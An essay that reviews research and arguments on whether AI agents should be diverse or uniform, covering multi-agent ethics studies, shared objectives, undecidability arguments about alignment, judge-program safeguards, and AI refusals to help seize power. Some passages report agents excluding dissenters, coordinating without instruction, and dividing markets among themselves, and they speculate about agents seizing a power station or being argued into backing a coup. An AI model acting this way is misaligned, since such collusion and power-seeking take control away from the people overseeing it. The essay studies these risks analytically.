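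Some agents did object, but in the consultancy tasks their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Like Madison's officials, a dissenting agent needs some power as well as a motive, and it is a weak check if the others can exclude it.

The researchers also told some agents to ignore ethics. The best teams, meaning those that no other team beat on both business and ethics, often consisted entirely of agents with this instruction or entirely of agents without it. So mixing agents with conflicting aims doesn't seem to have produced a useful check here.

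A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, reduced the problem in two of the three kinds of task. This table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Every agent in a team still ran on the same model, so better training can sometimes help without adding variety. The two OpenAI models in the study mostly showed no gap, but this isn't very reassuring because one scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team.

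Agents can also form teams that nobody planned. Gradient Institute reports that during training and testing at leading AI developers, agents that were each meant to work alone found each other and began to work together without being explicitly told to.

### What restores variety?

The easiest way to make models' answers more varied is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this worked reliably for open questions, and Gorecki and Hardt found that it produced some variety in predictions. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies that did this gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they only tried to differ.

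Two copies did best when they were given different instructions. When one picked randomly from its list and the other tried to differ in its own way, they matched only 4% of the time, which is as good as the human result. Identical agents can make different choices if something gives them different roles, just as the taxis used their number plates to choose different passengers.

But a prompt may change which city a model names without changing what it overlooks in a contract. According to Kim and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that neither different prompts nor more random output removed the narrowness they measured. Ballestero and colleagues also raised the models' "temperature", which makes their output more random. The models agreed slightly less often, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

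Personas, which tell a model to act as a particular kind of person, have had modest effects. Ballestero and colleagues gave each model 50 personas based on the age, job, education and other characteristics of their human participants. The models then behaved a little more like people but were still much worse than people at differing. When the partners were different models, personas didn't help them differ at all and made it harder for them to match.

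Buying models from different developers helps more with some problems than with others. When two models were trying to differ, two different models were a third as likely to clash as two copies of the same model. But in the tests Kim and colleagues studied, models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, so switching companies would leave most of the overlap. When Xu and colleagues calculated the results for all 1.9 million ways of assigning their 18 models to the five countries, the most diverse combination scored less than two points higher than the best single model.

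Training models differently could in principle add the most variety, because it can change what a model knows and what it tends to miss. Some evidence suggests that training does affect variety, but mainly by reducing it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which models trained to fit human preferences had a narrower range of concepts than the versions they started from, and a far narrower range than people. If most developers use similar preference training, buying from several of them will add less variety than the number of brands suggests.

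Jo and colleagues give a small example of how different methods can help. They trained 57 simple programs to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they compared programs built by different methods, they found that those built by one method shared errors. To run a similar experiment with language models, researchers would train otherwise identical models in different ways and count the mistakes the models still shared.

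### Do AI agents have lasting dispositions?

These studies mostly measure single answers, not lasting tendencies. In the matching experiment, every answer came from a separate conversation, with no memory of the others. An agent whose prompt says it is Brazilian is closer to playing a role than to having a stable character, because the next prompt can make it Nigerian. We also don't know whether an agent that gives cautious answers to a survey would be cautious with someone's money.

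Xu and colleagues tested whether agents keep their personas after seeing each other's answers. The diversity of the groups fell by an average of 1.3 points and didn't return to its original level over five rounds. That loss is small compared with typical scores of 20 to 36, so most of the differences remained. But reading survey answers for five rounds puts much less pressure on an agent than working for months with colleagues who disagree with it.

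The studies provide even less evidence about whether lasting differences would be useful. In another of their experiments, agents chose which public projects a city should fund. A more diverse group of five spread its votes over more kinds of project than a less diverse group. But the two groups represented different countries, and funding a wider range of projects isn't necessarily better for the city.

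A better test would compare two groups of agents with the same average caution, one mixed and one uniform, like the towns of Aston and Barton. Researchers would need to check that the agents kept their temperaments over weeks of work, including when colleagues pressed them to change, and then compare the quality of the two groups' results. This should be easier with AI agents than with people, because researchers can copy an agent exactly and give both groups the same problems.

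## Should AI systems share one objective?

Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask an AI assistant to negotiate the rent. People who argue about whether AI systems should share an objective may have any of four designs in mind:

| Design | The landlord's assistant | The tenant's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One objective for all systems | Wants the rent that is best overall | Wants the rent that is best overall |
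| One character serving many users | Honest and patient, seeks a higher rent | Honest and patient, seeks a lower rent |
| Shared limits with varied characters | Blunt and bold, but won't forge documents | Cautious and tactful, but won't forge documents |
| Deliberately conflicting objectives | Built to push rents up | Built to push rents down |

In the second design, copies of one model oppose each other only because their users do, as one barrister could argue either side of a case. The conflict ends once the landlord and the tenant agree. In the fourth, the developer has built the conflict into the systems, so they would keep opposing each other over rent after both people were satisfied. General-purpose assistants are closest to the second design, since a company trains one character and millions of people give it their own tasks. Developers can add shared limits to any of the other designs.

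Even the first design doesn't have to make people more alike. A hundred librarians could share the aim of finding each reader a book she will love, and the readers would still go home with different books. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose an aim of this kind for AI systems and the institutions that use them, which is to serve what people value without imposing one vision of a good life. They worry that simple measures flatten people's values. For example, a recommendation system reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to "engagement", which the company reduces to a count of daily users and investors reduce to quarterly revenue.

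If AI systems shared one objective, they would all rely on the same way of telling a real value from, say, an addiction, and a mistake about that would affect everybody. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to record why people care about things as well as what they choose, but acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

### The case for uniform systems

Uniform systems are easier to test. If a regulator has 1,000 days for testing, it can spend all of them on one model or ten days on each of a hundred. People who deal with the model also learn what to expect from it. Systems working toward the same outcome have no reason to deceive or obstruct each other, whereas one working to dam a river and another working to keep it flowing freely may both waste a great deal of effort.

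The safety benefit of uniformity depends on what it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose a country needs 100 AI systems, and each newly trained system has a 1% chance of a hidden, dangerous flaw. The country can train one system and copy it, or train 100 separately, in which case we assume the flaws are independent.

| | 100 copies of one system | 100 separately trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous systems | 1 | 1 |
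| Chance that at least one is dangerous | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that most are dangerous | 1% | Almost zero |

The average level of danger is the same, so this is a fair comparison of spread. The copies are far safer if one flawed system could cause a catastrophe by itself, for example by releasing a virus, but the separately trained systems are far safer if sound systems can contain a few flawed ones. Much of the disagreement about variety seems to come from people imagining different kinds of disaster.

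In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be either all aligned, meaning roughly that they pursue what people want them to, or all misaligned. Training such a system costs much more than running another copy, so organisations will tend to deploy many copies of the same one. Competitors will also tend to imitate whatever worked first. If he is right, it makes sense to put most of our effort into aligning the first such system, rather than planning for a struggle between aligned and misaligned systems.

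Hubinger predicts uniformity but doesn't show that it is desirable. If the systems are all misaligned in the same way, there will be no aligned one to warn us. But his argument is a problem for anyone who expects competition between companies to make AI safer by producing a variety of systems, especially since models from different companies already share many mistakes.

### Would everyone agree in the end?

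A single objective is more attractive if there is one right answer. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, suggested that an AI system should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He called this humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". On this view, many present disagreements come from mistakes that better thinking would correct.

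Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, object to the assumption behind proposals to give AI systems one objective. They call it the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one set of values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. AI researchers can likewise reject convergence and see what approach to safety follows.

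Their argument is roughly this:

1. Some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. For example, cultures differ on whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or shares according to effort.
2. Societies hold together anyway, because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people live with those who disagree with them. Someone may accept a judge's ruling because she respects the process, even though she thinks the ruling is wrong.
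3. An AI system with one community's norms will seem rude or hostile in another, and people may lose trust in it and in the institutions that use it.
4. So developers should fit AI systems to their context, let communities customise them, keep adapting them, and spread authority over them among several bodies.

Step 1 doesn't show that people would still disagree under ideal conditions, because nobody has observed such conditions. Leibo and colleagues partly avoid this objection by treating convergence as an open question and not relying on it. That seems sensible, because even if everyone would agree after a million years of reflection, an AI system has to act before then.

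But Leibo and colleagues' conclusion doesn't require AI systems with conflicting objectives. Copies of one model could share the objective "respect the norms of the place you are in" and still behave bluntly in one country and indirectly in another. Leibo and colleagues also accept that coexistence often depends on widely held rules of procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, though they regard these as products of history rather than timeless truths. Their view therefore fits AI systems with varied characters and shared limits better than systems that vary without limits.

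Customisation also raises the question of whose norms count. If a community's customs give women or low castes fewer rights, a system that follows all of them will help to enforce that inequality. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes", so somebody has to decide which local norms the systems should refuse to follow, and people who disagree about values will disagree about that decision too.

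### Varied methods or varied aims?

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from one extremely capable model. They say a diverse team explores more possible solutions, takes longer to settle on a misleading one, and can include both careful and adventurous members. These arguments draw on models of human science such as Zollman's and Hong and Page's, so they have the limits we saw earlier.

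Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. Developers can make a model's output more random, prompt copies of the model to take different perspectives (such as an economist's and a political theorist's), or build models with different data and designs. They think the third creates the deepest differences, because a model built on different principles may fail in different places.

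All three are mainly differences in method. Singer and Garzino Demo describe small teams whose members share an objective and check each other's work, like a jury. But for larger communities they recommend "varied and partly conflicting objectives", so that some agents have a reason to pursue ideas that the rest consider unpromising. They imagine artificial funding agencies and rival research groups, because a cautious manager in charge of everything might stop a strange idea too early.

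This repeats Kitcher's argument about ambitious chemists, which is weaker for AI agents because a developer can assign 30 of them to the less popular method. Singer and Garzino Demo themselves point out that AI agents don't have the personal tensions that make disagreement a problem for people. By the same reasoning, agents that don't want fame shouldn't need rivalry to keep them on an unpopular project.

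An agent trained to believe in an idea might search harder than one told to pursue it, since sincere dissenters influence people more than appointed ones do. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of agent the same unsolved problems. Even then, the rival groups would disagree only about which idea deserves funding, while the people running the whole system would still want to find the right answer.

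### What makes a group of agents a society?

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose that a group of AI agents counts as a society only if it has four properties: individual objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and enough scale and complexity. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that write software together don't qualify, because they exist only to serve their common goal. This definition might seem to give a reason for separate objectives.

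But individual objectives can be alike. In Lee and colleagues' example, every trader in a market wants to maximise its own profit. An objective counts as individual if the agent can pursue it even when this conflicts with other agents' objectives or with the aims of the whole system. In the terms used here, the traders have like motives without a uniform objective. Agents that serve different users also have individual objectives, so the second design could produce a society from copies of a single model.

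The proposal is a definition for researchers, and it doesn't show that we should want such societies. Lee and colleagues expect individual objectives to make competition and conflict possible, and they want to study dangers such as collusion and deception. They cite research in which AI agents in competitive markets divided the market among themselves without being told to. A hospital has no reason to turn a well-coordinated team of AI agents into a society just to meet the definition.

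### Agents built to disagree

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues defend the fourth design most directly in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026). They use "neurodivergent", which normally describes people whose minds work in atypical ways, for AI agents that developers deliberately give different objectives. One agent might maximise good outcomes, another follow rules, another seek truth and another look for novelty. They argue that because perfect alignment is impossible, we should build competing systems that check each other's extremes, and let none dominate (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026).

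The claim of impossibility relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, apply this to AI agents as follows:

1. Take any program *M* and input *x*. Build an AI agent that runs *M* on *x* as part of its internal processing.
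2. Design the agent so that its answers settle down if *M* stops, and keep changing for ever if it doesn't.
3. Suppose we had a method that could tell whether any given agent's answers will settle down. We could apply it to this agent and learn whether *M* stops.
4. Turing proved that no method can do this for every *M* and *x*. So no method can tell, for every agent, whether its answers will settle down.

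The argument works up to this point. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result from the agent they constructed to any agent based on a language model, and conclude that AI behaviour is ultimately unpredictable and uncontrollable. That doesn't follow. No method can determine what *every* program will do, but we can still know what many particular programs do, such as one that prints "hello" and then stops.

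Undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many cases. For one particular AI system, the question "is it aligned?" has a yes-or-no answer once we have defined the terms precisely. One of two trivial programs gives that answer correctly, namely the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no". We may have no idea which program is right, but that is a different problem from undecidability. (Some individual programs do have behaviour that a given set of axioms can't settle, such as a program that searches for a contradiction in those very axioms. Somebody might show this about a real AI system, but the proof above doesn't.)

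Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same mathematics but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that no program can check whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they argue that engineers can build systems from parts already proved safe, just as we can write programs that we know will stop.

Their simplest design adds a "judge" program that checks each output of a model. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. As long as the model and the judge always finish their calculations, the system will only produce outputs that the judge accepts. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. An agent that runs a network repeatedly might not, but its designers can make it stop after a set number of steps.

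The weak point is the judge, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful output. Testing every input isn't practical either. A network with a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, which would take roughly 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second. Melo and colleagues therefore show that Turing's theorem doesn't rule out safe AI, but not that safe AI is within reach.

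The proof also wouldn't be a reason to prefer variety, even if it applied to every AI system. A group of interacting agents is a large computation, so if we can't predict any sufficiently powerful program, we can't predict the group either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that steering an AI system is impossible for the same reason. If that were true, it would be hard to see how other agents could steer it to safety.

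A second argument for giving agents unrelated objectives is that the chance of all of them becoming harmful falls exponentially as we add more. If each of five agents has an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001%. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, so the group is safer only if the others can stop it. Unrelated objectives also don't make failures independent. An agent built to prove theorems and one built to plant forests might both benefit from taking control of the same power station.

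### What happened in the debates

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran ten debates on topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. Each debate had two groups. One consisted of commercial AI models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and a human expert who made provocative arguments. The other consisted of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Two of the open models had instructions to provoke the rest.

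The commercial models mostly kept to cautious positions. The open models changed positions more often, and their comments fell into more than 12 clusters by meaning, compared with at most five for the commercial models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concluded that the open group was more diverse and therefore more resilient.

The first half of that conclusion is uncertain because the groups differed in several ways. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the open models probably varied more because they had two provocateurs rather than one. The commercial models also faced a person instead of an AI agent. Only 40% of the score for stable opinions depended on a comment's meaning, while emotional tone and complexity counted for 30% each,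 so an agent's opinions could seem less stable when only its tone had changed.

The second half doesn't follow from the experiment, which didn't measure whether a varied group prevented any harm. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs, whose suggestions included government by AI to protect the environment. Whether being easy to influence helps or hurts depends on whether the other agents are right. King's College London reasonably argues that a rigid model may be hard to correct once it has gone wrong, but the experiment tested how far provocateurs could push the models, not whether good arguments could correct a harmful one.

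A useful experiment would have AI agents perform a task rather than only talk. Researchers could ask groups to run a simulated power grid, secretly instruct one member of each group to sabotage it, and count the blackouts. Members would share an objective in some groups and have conflicting objectives in others. If the groups with conflicting objectives caught more saboteurs without causing more trouble themselves, that would be evidence for giving AI systems different objectives.

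### How much moral variety should people in power have?

A model from the philosopher William MacAskill suggests why variety among decision-makers might be valuable, and also when it becomes dangerous. It concerns people who hold power after AI has transformed the economy, rather than AI systems themselves. There are three kinds of powerholder:

- "Bodhisattvas" (a Buddhist term for people who seek enlightenment for the sake of others) have worked out what is really valuable and will spend most of their resources on it.
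- "Rivals" are just as ambitious but want to use the same resources for something incompatible.
- "Easygoers" are content with what they can get nearby.

Suppose an auction divides up the resources of space. Easygoers bid for nearby galaxies, and bodhisattvas and rivals share the enormous remainder. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

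*B/(R + B)*

If there are no bodhisattvas, the value is about zero.

Now suppose we choose *N* powerholders at random from a population in which a fraction *p* are bodhisattvas and a fraction *q* are rivals. Each ambitious person we happen to choose is a bodhisattva with probability *p/(p + q)*, so the expected value is this fraction multiplied by the chance of choosing at least one ambitious person:

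*p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]*

Adding people helps until the group is likely to include someone ambitious, and after that it makes little difference. But a larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone who would ruin everything for everyone, perhaps by carrying out a threat. If one destroyer is enough to reduce the value to zero, we multiply the result by the chance that there are none. (This is a very good approximation when destroyers are rare.) The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival:

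| Powerholders | Value with no destroyers | Value if 1 in 100,000 is a destroyer | Value if 1 in 10 million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0% | 45% |

In the middle case, the best number is about 15,000. All these rates are guesses. In an essay that extends MacAskill's model, the estimated share of people who are bodhisattvas ranges from one in four to one in a million, and the share who are destroyers from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

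The essay adds two other benefits of variety. First, people with different aims can agree to fund something they all value a little. Suppose each of *N* people values a unit of spending on a common project at *m*, and a unit on their own favourite project at 1. If everyone moves one unit to the common project, each person loses 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* is larger than *1/m*. With *m* = 0.001, it takes more than 1,000 people. Second, powerholders can challenge each other's moral views, whereas a dictator may hear only from flatterers. The first few hundred people probably provide most of this second benefit.

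From these models together, the essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Its author guesses that the best number is actually higher. People who seize power together usually have similar backgrounds, so 10,000 of them may hold far fewer views than 10,000 strangers would. The estimate also leaves out whether it is fair for so few people to decide everyone's future, which seems to me the best reason for wanting many more.

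Only part of this carries over to AI systems. A million copies of one model count as a single draw from the population, so billions of agents may have only a few dozen different characters among them. Developers also don't choose those characters at random. If they knew how to build a bodhisattva, they could build one without producing thousands of other characters. If they don't know which values are right, the theoretical model gives a reason to leave power with many different people, and to have AI systems serve those people rather than pursue aims of their own.

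The point about destroyers applies most directly to AI systems. At 100,000 powerholders, making destroyers a hundred times rarer raises the value from 18% to 50%, without changing the number of bodhisattvas or rivals. A shared limit that stops AI systems from helping anyone to destroy everything would have much the same effect. This is a strong argument for the third design, because it suggests that firm limits make variety safer and so allow more of it.

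### Can one refusal replace many consciences?

AI developers have begun to limit how their models can help people seize power. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, forbids them to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It notes that such plans have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that replacing soldiers and officials with AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution's criteria for legitimacy are whether people gained power by a fair process, whether they remain accountable, and whether they act openly.

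The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, addresses the question less directly. It says that humanity should stay in control of how AI is used, and it commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life, all of which a would-be dictator would want help with.

If every copy of an AI model refuses an order, a ruler who depends on that model has no willing copy to use instead. In this respect, a shared refusal is better than relying on individual human consciences, which differ. The commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had enough willing men to replace those who refused to shoot.

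But a shared refusal can also fail everywhere at once. Anthropic's constitution warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes add up. If a general finds an argument that persuades one copy that his coup is lawful, he can use it on all of them. He can also practise in private, because a new copy normally knows nothing about earlier attempts, whereas a soldier who has heard a suspicious request will remember it and may warn his friends. In a disputed election, soldiers would probably disagree about who had won, but copies of one model might all support the same wrong side.

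Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution to refuse some requests even from Anthropic, but Anthropic could rewrite that constitution. A government might force a company to make such a change, or train the limit out of an open model itself. Human consciences are harder to control in this way because no single organisation forms them all. Shared limits would therefore be more reliable if several developers adopted them separately and outsiders could check that the models still followed them.

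Refusals also matter partly because other people see them, as with Richardson and Ruckelshaus in the Watergate affair. If an AI system refuses in a private conversation, nobody else may know. Both companies currently discourage their models from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, which is sensible while the models still misjudge situations. But it means that a model's refusal does less to alert others than a minister's resignation does.

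AI systems' shared refusal to take part in a coup can add to human consciences, but it would be a risky replacement for them. An army could let AI systems fly its drones and still require human officers to approve each attack. Anyone attempting a coup would then have to overcome both the model's refusal and the officers' consciences. This works only if the drones won't fly without the officers' approval. Otherwise, whoever controls the drones can ignore the officers.
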